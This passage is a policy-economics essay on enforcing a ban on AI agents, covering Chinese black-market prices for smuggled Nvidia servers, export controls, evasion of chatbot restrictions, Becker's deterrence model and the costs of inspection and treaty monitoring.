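The range for June is wide because the Financial Times reported an American price of about $400,000, while Reuters had reported $550,000 weeks earlier. With the Reuters figure, the premium rose only slightly between April and June. Over the whole year, though, it clearly rose, because the Chinese price increased more than fivefold while the American price hardly changed.

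These figures come from small numbers of traders, most of them anonymous, and some are asking prices. A vendor who asks $3.4 million for a server may accept less, and only the price a buyer pays sets a minimum on what the server is worth.

In late 2025 the premium was only 1.1. American controls on advanced chips had been in force for three years, but a Chinese company could still get the newest server for about 14% more than an American company paid. Demand was already strong, so the low premium mostly shows that smuggling was easy. It greatly understated how much Chinese companies wanted the chips, because within a year some were paying several times as much.

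### Why the price rose

Traders mostly attribute the price rise to American enforcement. The US government stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. One trader told the Financial Times that dealing in the chips was becoming riskier for intermediaries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. The added risk would raise r in the formula above, and the loss of supply routes would make the chips scarcer.

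On May 31 the US Commerce Department also clarified that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026).

But demand was also rising. The Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. A worldwide shortage of memory chips also raised the cost of AI hardware. Even servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, rose in price in China from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000.

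The Chinese government added to the shortage by holding up most imports of Nvidia's H200, an older and weaker chip than the B300. The United States now lets Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing wants companies to rely less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

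The H200's price tripled even though American policy had become more lenient, while the price of servers with the newer chips rose about fivefold, to more than 20 million yuan. If demand, memory costs and Chinese policy would have tripled both prices, tighter American enforcement would account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. This comparison is very rough, because a company that can't get a B300 may buy an H200 instead, so enforcement against one chip also raises the price of the other. It still suggests that enforcement explains less of the increase than traders' accounts imply.

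It also means Beijing could lower the premium quickly. Releasing 600,000 H200s would supply 75,000 servers, and many companies would have much less reason to pay $3 million for a B300 server. American officials might wrongly conclude from the falling price that smuggling had become easier.

### The remote-access rule

Until November, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, described its new rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule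 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B300 can do 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or 56,000 units, so the threshold is about 214 chips, or 27 servers. That is very small for a commercial data centre, so the rule covers almost any large rental business with Chinese customers.

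Most of the autumn's price rise came before the government announced the rule, so the announcement can't have caused it. B300 servers went from $2 million in September to $2.8 million by early November. The further rise to between $3 million and $3.4 million may be partly due to the rule, or to a quota Nvidia had already set, which required its cloud partners to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. Buyers may also have anticipated the rule, since lawyers had generally expected parts of it.

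Outside China, the rule had the opposite effect. Sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres serving Chinese companies, and rental prices dipped as Asian data centres looked for American customers, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. The rule can therefore widen the premium by raising demand for smuggled servers in China and lowering prices elsewhere, which gives smugglers more to gain from each server. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be visible until after mid-February 2027.

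### How many chips get through

The price of smuggled chips is much easier to interpret alongside the number smuggled. If the price rises while fewer chips arrive, enforcement or some other limit on supply is probably responsible. If both rise, demand is probably growing faster than enforcement can restrict supply. Nobody has a reliable monthly count of smuggled chips, but there are several rough estimates of the total.

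In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers costing $300,000 to $500,000 each, it would represent roughly 50,000 to 85,000 chips. Trade records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, and these records cover only one route.

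The chip-industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total far higher, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His estimate includes rentals that companies may have considered legal.

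Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the claim could be true of its own sales and still badly misleading about China. A million chips could be a modest share of Nvidia's total sales and a large share of what Chinese developers have. The share of Chinese developers' chips matters more for a ban on dangerous AI, because what evaders can do depends on how many chips they have.

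### What the buyers are paying for

A Chinese buyer pays about $2.65 million more for a server than an American does, taking the middle of November's range. Over four years of use, that is roughly $660,000 a year, or $83,000 per chip. The customs firm in the previous section could pay this premium on ten chips and still keep about $2.7 million of its $3.5 million yearly gain. So a premium as high as China's would not stop an evader with a profitable agent, although it would stop many with less valuable uses for the chips.

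In April, companies in China were paying as much as 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month to rent a B300 server on a one-year contract. At that rate, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan for a server would need 37 months to recover the price, not counting electricity. A buyer who paid the American price would need 20 months. The Financial Times found that Chinese rents were at or somewhat above American levels, so buyers in China were paying nearly twice as much for a machine that rented for about the same amount. Some probably expected rents to rise, and others may have wanted a machine that no foreign supplier could switch off.

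Chinese companies also buy less powerful chips that American law allows. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The B300 premium therefore measures the extra value of the best chips over these cards, Chinese chips and chips rented abroad. Better substitutes would lower the premium, just as better legal services would reduce the gain from using a banned agent.

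### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The order applied to the company, so Italians who got around the block faced no punishment.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had adapted quickly and that their work had suffered because of the disruption of adapting.

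Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), followed more than 36,000 users and found mixed effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT doubled anyone's output. The two-day fall could partly reflect time spent looking for a way around the block. Also, in early 2023 the chatbot could only suggest code for a person to copy.

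The recovery is more useful evidence. A service that hides a user's location costs a few dollars a month, so the Italians who paid for one showed only that ChatGPT was worth at least that much to them. Like the chip price, this is a minimum, but it is so low that we can learn almost nothing from it about ChatGPT's real value. When evasion is cheap, neither the price people pay nor the loss of output measures how much they wanted the banned product.

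### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy tested whether this kept scientists there from using it. They trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve", and ran it on abstracts of papers that scientists posted online before publication.

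By August 2023, about one abstract in eight showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the share was higher in countries where OpenAI didn't allow access. Because scientists who aren't native English speakers might use ChatGPT more to polish their English, Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They still found more use in the restricted ones. The difference also appeared before China's first major legal chatbot became widely available.

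Many people who wanted the chatbot clearly used it despite the restrictions. This doesn't show that the restrictions increased use, because scientists in these countries may differ in other ways, such as the pressure on them to publish in English, and the method finds only text left mostly as the chatbot wrote it. Like Italians, these scientists faced little risk in using the chatbot, and they needed only a few minutes' access to improve an abstract. Running an agent for months would require steadier access and leave more records.

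### Forbidden AI at work

Employees who use AI against company policy are more like people who would evade a ban, because they could lose their jobs. In a 2023 survey of more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries by Salesforce, a business software company, 55% of those who used generative AI at work had used tools their employer hadn't approved, and 40% had used banned tools. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, almost half of employees had used AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

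Small gains are enough to produce this behaviour when detection is unlikely. Suppose AI saves an office worker two hours a week, worth $80, and being caught would cost $20,000 in lost pay. The worker comes out ahead on average by breaking the rule as long as the chance of being caught is below 0.4% a week, or about 18% a year.

However, these surveys count anyone who has ever broken a rule, so somebody who once pasted an email into a banned chatbot counts as much as somebody who uses it all day. They don't show how much the rules reduced use. Employers do seem to have considerable influence. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that 83% of Danish workers in occupations suited to AI used chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% when it didn't. Lack of encouragement is much milder than a ban, so a ban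 with some checking might reduce use further.

The surveys also suggest how a firm might break a ban on agents without its owners deciding to. An employee who has to approve 200 orders a day could go home early by letting an agent approve them, and the firm might never know that it was running an agent.

### How much carries over to a ban on agents

Chinese companies want B300s for every kind of AI, including the bounded services that a ban on agents would allow. The premium they pay therefore reflects the value of computing power as a whole, while the incentive to run an illegal agent depends on the value gap. Suppose a server earns $1.5 million a year running legal services and $2 million running an agent. A company with no other source of computing power might pay up to $2 million a year for the server. If it could buy a legal server with monitoring that blocked agents, it would pay at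 most $500,000 a year more for an unmonitored one. Multiplying legal prices by China's premium would probably overstate what evaders would pay in a services world with plenty of licensed chips.

The chip controls are also American rules that many other countries don't share. Sellers can buy B300s legally in the United States and elsewhere, and a Chinese buyer is more at risk of American sanctions than of imprisonment in China. A global ban could remove much of the legal supply that smugglers use, which would make unmonitored chips scarcer and more expensive. It could also punish buyers, which would lower what they are willing to pay. The price could rise or fall, but both changes should reduce the number of chips that reach evaders.

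Banned agents might sell for almost nothing on the black market, because they are so easy to copy once somebody has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Pirated films likewise cost less than legal ones even though millions of people want them. A government enforcing a ban therefore could not tell from a price of zero whether nobody wanted an agent or everybody already had it. But it could learn a good deal from the price of unmonitored chips, especially if it also knew how many were in use.

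## How much enforcement would be needed

A ban deters someone who weighs the risks if the punishment, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is larger than the gain from cheating. The customs firm that could make $3.5 million a year from an illegal agent would obey the law if it had a 5% chance each year of losing more than $70 million. Few firms of its size have $70 million to lose, so deterrence depends mostly on how often the authorities find evaders.

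### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker worked out this condition in a paper of 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that paper, assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. The expected value of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money and U is how much the offender values each outcome. If every dollar matters equally to the offender, this simplifies to Y − p × f. The law then deters when

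p × f > G

where G is the gain over the best legal alternative. With G at $3.5 million, a 1% chance of conviction requires a punishment worth more than $350 million, and a 50% chance requires only $7 million. If the firm and its owner can pay no more than $20 million, the chance must exceed 17.5%.

The probability p is an evader's chance of conviction, which is lower than the chance of discovery. If investigators notice one evader in three and courts convict half of those, p is about 17%, slightly below the level needed.

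Catching offenders costs the state much more than raising fines, which costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish them very severely. This doesn't work well against firms, because a firm with $20 million loses the same amount whether the fine is $20 million or $350 million. Studies of seven serious crimes in the 1960s, including robbery and burglary, also found that offences usually fell more when the chance of conviction rose than when punishment rose by the same percentage. Becker inferred that these offenders liked risk. Company directors may well be more cautious than these offenders, but limited liability encourages them to gamble, because the owners keep all the profits and can lose only what they put in.

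### What each punishment adds

If the customs firm had to forfeit its $3.5 million profit for the year as well as pay the $20 million fine, the chance of conviction needed to deter it would fall only from 17.5% to 14.9%.

Forfeiture matters more when the authorities can recover the profits of earlier years. A firm that plans to cheat for ten years, with a 5% chance of conviction each year, has a 60% chance of avoiding conviction altogether. A fine alone would have to exceed $70 million to deter this firm. If a convicted firm also forfeits everything it has earned from the agent, a fine of about $52 million is enough, provided the owner has not already spent the money.

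A firm that loses its licence loses its future lawful profits, so the threat of cancellation deters best when lawful business is profitable. If evaders have already pushed the price of a customs declaration below the cost of preparing one lawfully, a law-abiding broker's licence is worth very little, and the threat to cancel it is weak just when many firms are cheating.

Prison can deter people who have no money to pay a fine. Becker values a sentence as the earnings a person loses plus what they would pay to avoid prison's restrictions, so the same sentence usually costs a high earner more. Prison also costs the rest of society more than a fine does. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, but a prison needs guards and buildings, and society loses the prisoner's work.

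The table adds up these punishments for the customs firm, assuming that the licence is worth $15 million and that the owner would pay $30 million to avoid a likely sentence.

| What the evader loses if convicted | Total loss | Chance of conviction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $20 million | $20 million | 17.5% |
| Fine and the year's profit | $23.5 million | 14.9% |
| Fine, profit and licence | $38.5 million | 9.1% |
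| Fine, profit, licence and prison | $68.5 million | 5.1% |

Combining punishments reduces the detection needed by more than two-thirds. But if every offence carries the heaviest punishment, someone who has already broken the law has no reason to keep the offence small. An owner who faces 20 years in prison for automating customs forms risks no extra punishment by letting the agent do something much more dangerous.

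### Real and proposed penalties

Existing fines under the European Union's AI Act are a useful comparison, although the Act does not ban agents. Providers of general-purpose AI models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a large firm could save 15% of its turnover each year by running agents illegally. A 3% fine would cancel only a fifth of one year's saving, so the firm would still profit even if the authorities caught it every year. If the chance of conviction were 20% a year, the fine would have to exceed 75% of turnover to make evasion unprofitable on average.

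The problem is worse for firms that mostly sell work an agent can do. The customs firm's gain is 58% of its $6 million turnover, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be only $180,000. The €15 million maximum would come much closer to deterring the firm. For a large AI company, the European Commission's power to restrict access to the European market is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

The proposed American ban is far harsher. Sanders and Casar would punish individuals who violate or try to circumvent it with up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which the news site MeriTalk says means forced dissolution and cancellation of their charters. In Britain, the private member's bill would create new criminal offences, with large fines or imprisonment as possible penalties,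 according to Pinsent Masons.

Dissolution is a major threat to an established AI laboratory, which could lose all its lawful revenue over one illegal project, but it is almost no threat to a company set up last month to break the law.

Chip smugglers often use such companies. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American criminal cases since November 2025, in which prosecutors charged eleven people over roughly $974 million of chips and servers. One company in Tampa presented itself as an estate agency. Prosecutors say it received $3.89 million from China and exported 400 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. A Texas company allegedly labelled chips as "adapter modules", and the local US attorney said the company had almost no assets. Dissolving either company would have cost its owners very little, so the real deterrent was a prison sentence of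 up to 20 years.

That deterrent has not stopped the trade. If each chip cost $40,000 to $70,000, including its share of the server, the four cases cover about 14,000 to 24,000 chips. Nanos and colleagues' estimate implies that around a million restricted chips reached China, so the cases cover only about 2% of them. A smuggler's chance of going to prison may be much higher than 2%, because one investigation can end a scheme that has run for years, and more cases will probably follow.

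If the chance of being caught were 2%, deterring a smuggler who made $1 million on a single server would take a punishment worth $50 million, and 20 years in prison might be enough. Deterring a smuggler who made $100 million on a hundred servers would take a punishment worth $5 billion, but the maximum sentence for each violation stays the same, and nobody can serve more than a lifetime. Prison therefore deters small evaders better than large ones, unless the authorities are much more likely to catch the large ones.

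### Why fines do not work on states

A government that cheats controls its own police and courts, so nobody can make it pay a fine. Even if it did pay, the money would come from taxpayers rather than from the officials who chose to cheat.

Draft treaties rely on other kinds of pressure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, published a draft in 2025 that starts with measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, it would let countries sabotage or attack the computing facilities of a state that was developing superintelligence. Trade restrictions deter only if they cost the cheating state more than it expects to gain, and they also hurt the countries that impose them. An attack could do more damage than the state expects to gain, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres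 over ambiguous evidence is hard to believe.

A more credible response to cheating, as in Gan's model, is for the other state to restart its own AI development. This works only if that state discovers the cheating early enough, so both states have to pay for monitoring. Each will do so as long as monitoring costs less than the agreement is worth to it.

The necessary monitoring gets more expensive as the pause goes on, because growing computing power lets a secret programme catch up with the leader sooner. In Gan's example, after about a year and a half of the pause, a secret programme can catch up in less than 6.9 months, and from then on the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

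| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both states also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The states never agree |

A rival with as much computing power as the leader would be even harder to deter. It could catch up in 4.4 months and would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is longer than any of these agreements would last.

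These months are illustrations, not forecasts. A treaty that capped the number of chips could lengthen the pause, but inspectors would then have to enforce the cap as well. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, but a government may object more to the risk of foreign inspectors learning secrets.

### Which evaders a ban has to stop

Stopping every evader is rarely worth the cost. Becker adds up what crime costs society as

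L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

where O is the number of offences, D is the net harm they do and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing them, with b close to zero for fines and above 1 for prison. The best policy minimises the total. It leaves some offenders free if catching them would cost more than the harm they do.

This is sensible advice for a customs agent that occasionally enters the wrong tariff code. But if one agent could cause a catastrophe, D is enormous even when O is 1. A practical ban would therefore concentrate on the few systems that could do great harm and accept much small-scale cheating. How well this works depends on whether the dangerous systems are also the large ones.

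Training a powerful new model takes a lot of hardware. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's B300, 1,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. Those chips would cost about $70 million at legal prices, or $400 million at November's black-market prices in China. They would use around 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes. Even a small data centre like this needs a building, a supplier, a power contract and staff.

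Running an existing model takes much less, though nobody knows how much. A B300 running all year at its maximum speed on 4-bit numbers could support about 50 of the most efficient agents in Sytsma's range, while one of the least efficient would need about 20 B300s.

The customs firm's ten chips would fit in two servers and fall far below the American remote-access rule's threshold of about 214 B300s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, equivalent to six or seven B300s. That would cover the firm, but also very many universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

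### What inspection costs

Enforcement agencies have tiny budgets compared with the markets they police. BIS, the American export-control agency, had about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025, about a fifth of the value of the hardware in the four smuggling cases. The same budget also pays for the bureau's licensing work and the control of many other goods.

The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does this at about 1,300 facilities and other locations, at an average cost of a little over €100,000 each. If the world had 10,000 data centres worth inspecting, the same spending per site would come to about €1.2 billion a year. AI inspections might cost more, because inspectors can identify uranium whatever its owner intends to do with it, but a chip running an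 illegal agent looks much like one running a legal service.

Inspecting the users of AI would be far more expensive than inspecting data centres. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and leads to conviction for half of the evaders inspected. To give every evader a 10% chance of conviction each year, the authorities would have to inspect a fifth of all firms. For the 101 firms in the customs example, this would take about 20 inspections and $1 million a year. For the roughly six million American firms with employees, it would take 1.2 million inspections and $60 billion a year.

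That is about 0.2% of American output. By comparison, Becker's figures imply that the United States spent about 0.8% of its national income on police, courts and corrections in 1965. An effective ban on small-scale use would therefore require a large new branch of law enforcement, though this would not be impossible. The authorities could greatly reduce the cost by concentrating on trades where human review is expensive, since firms in other trades gain little from breaking the ban.

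### What society should be willing to pay

Research on how much to spend on reducing AI risk supports budgets far above today's. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the danger with Covid-19. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

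Jones also makes a more general calculation from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, more than 5% of output per person. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year, about 1,600 times the export-control bureau's budget.

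By the same arithmetic, spending $60 billion a year on inspections is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death over 20 years by about 0.035 percentage points. Inspections that caught only customs brokers and missed the one dangerous project would not lower the risk enough to justify the spending.

A ban would also deprive society of the value agents would have produced, which could far exceed the inspectors' wages. The next table applies Jones's method to the earlier estimates of the value gap, for a population of 340 million. It shows how much the ban would have to reduce the risk of death over 20 years to justify the lost output alone.

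| Estimate of the yearly value gap | Cost per person a year | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $24 billion (low estimate for labour) | $71 | 0.014 percentage points |
| $420 billion (high estimate for labour) | $1,235 | 0.25 points |
| $3.7 trillion (RAND, very cautious planner) | $10,900 | 2.2 points |
| $8.6 trillion (RAND, least cautious planner) | $25,300 | 5.1 points |

If the estimates for labour are right, even people who think AI is fairly safe should accept a ban that works. On RAND's figures, which probably overstate the gap, a ban is worth accepting only if AI is much more dangerous than that. The arithmetic is also less reliable in the lower half of the table, because most people who would pay $5,000 a year to avoid a 1% risk don't earn enough to pay $50,000 a year to avoid a 10% risk.

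*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure for spending on safety. Assuming that nobody can stop AI development, it estimates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to make AI safe, even if the risk were at the very low end of expert opinion. In the United States, that would be around $2 trillion a year. The figure is high partly because the planner expects safe AI to raise growth to 30% a year, so there is a very rich future to protect. A ban on agents would forgo some of that growth, so the 10% is better evidence for spending on safe AI than for spending on a ban.

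### Cheaper computing and open models

Inspectors may not be able to find today's evaders in two years, as the cost of running agents falls. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an operation that now spends $13 million a year on computing for its agents could do the same work for $1 million a year after one year, $77,000 after two and about $6,000 after three.

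The amount of hardware needed also falls. At the Chinese rents of April 2026, $13 million a year pays for about 40 servers, with 320 B300 chips in total, enough to exceed the threshold of the American remote-access rule. If the saving came entirely from needing fewer chips, the same work would take about 25 chips after one year and two after two years. Two chips could be kept in an office, where inspections of data centres would not find them.

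This probably overstates how fast the change is for agents. Benchmark questions are short, while an agent may work for months, and some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips rather than from needing fewer of them. The evader in the example also wants only what agents could do in the first year. A ban most needs to stop people who want the newest abilities, and they will still need a lot of hardware.

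Training a model of a given ability also takes fewer operations over time, which weakens any legal limit on operations. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need about 10^24 in two years. A developer could then build it legally under the American bill's pause. To keep covering models with the same abilities, lawmakers would have to lower the limit by the same factor, and each reduction would bring many more computers under inspection.

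Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make a ban harder to enforce. Only its developer can run a closed model, so a handful of companies can see how customers use these models and can cut off their access. But a firm that downloads an open model needs nobody's permission to run it, and no other company can see how the firm uses it. Governments can forbid new releases, but they can't recall copies that people already have. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban passed now would leave fairly capable agents in circulation permanently.

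Existing copies of open models would stop improving unless people kept developing them illegally. An old agent becomes less dangerous as defences improve, and less profitable as legal services overtake it. A government could therefore reasonably treat old open models as a nuisance and focus on preventing the release of much stronger ones.

### Better legal services

Governments can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Becker's theory implies that people commit fewer offences when their lawful income rises, because they have more to lose and less to gain. The equivalent for an AI ban is to make supervised services so cheap and good that an illegal agent adds little.

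The legal price of a declaration can greatly affect how much enforcement is needed. If better review tools cut that price from $60 to $40, the chance of conviction needed to deter an evader who can lose at most $20 million would fall from 17.5% to 7.5%. A stricter rule that raised the price to $100 would raise the required chance to 37.5%.

If inspections convict half of the evaders they reach, cutting the price of a declaration from $60 to $40 lets the authorities inspect 15% of customs firms a year instead of 35%. This saves about $1 million on inspections, while importers save $202 million on their 10.1 million declarations. Better review tools would be worth paying for even if nobody cheated, because they lower prices for importers who obey the law, which stricter inspections don't do.

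A government could also lower the price of the legal service by requiring less review, but the service would then behave more like the banned agent. Better tools lower the price without this problem, as long as a person still checks the doubtful declarations.

Whether better services can keep up with cheaper agents depends on how fast each improves. The last table assumes that the legal price falls by 20% a year, which is a guess. It also assumes that the agent's whole cost is computing, which falls 13-fold. Hiding still costs $15 a declaration, and all the saving in computing comes from needing fewer chips.

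| Years from now | Legal price | Agent's cost | Evader's yearly gain | Chance of conviction needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60.00 | $10.00 | $3.5 million | 17.5% | 10 |
| 1 | $48.00 | $0.77 | $3.2 million | 16% | 1 |
| 2 | $38.40 | $0.06 | $2.3 million | 12% | Part of one |
| 3 | $30.72 | Under $0.01 | $1.6 million | 8% | Part of one |

The agent fits on a single chip after one year, but the gain from using it takes nearly three years to fall by half. Between those points, inspectors looking for hardware would miss the firm, and it would still have a strong reason to cheat. The authorities would have to examine the firm's work instead, for instance by asking how 25 brokers reviewed 100,000 declarations.
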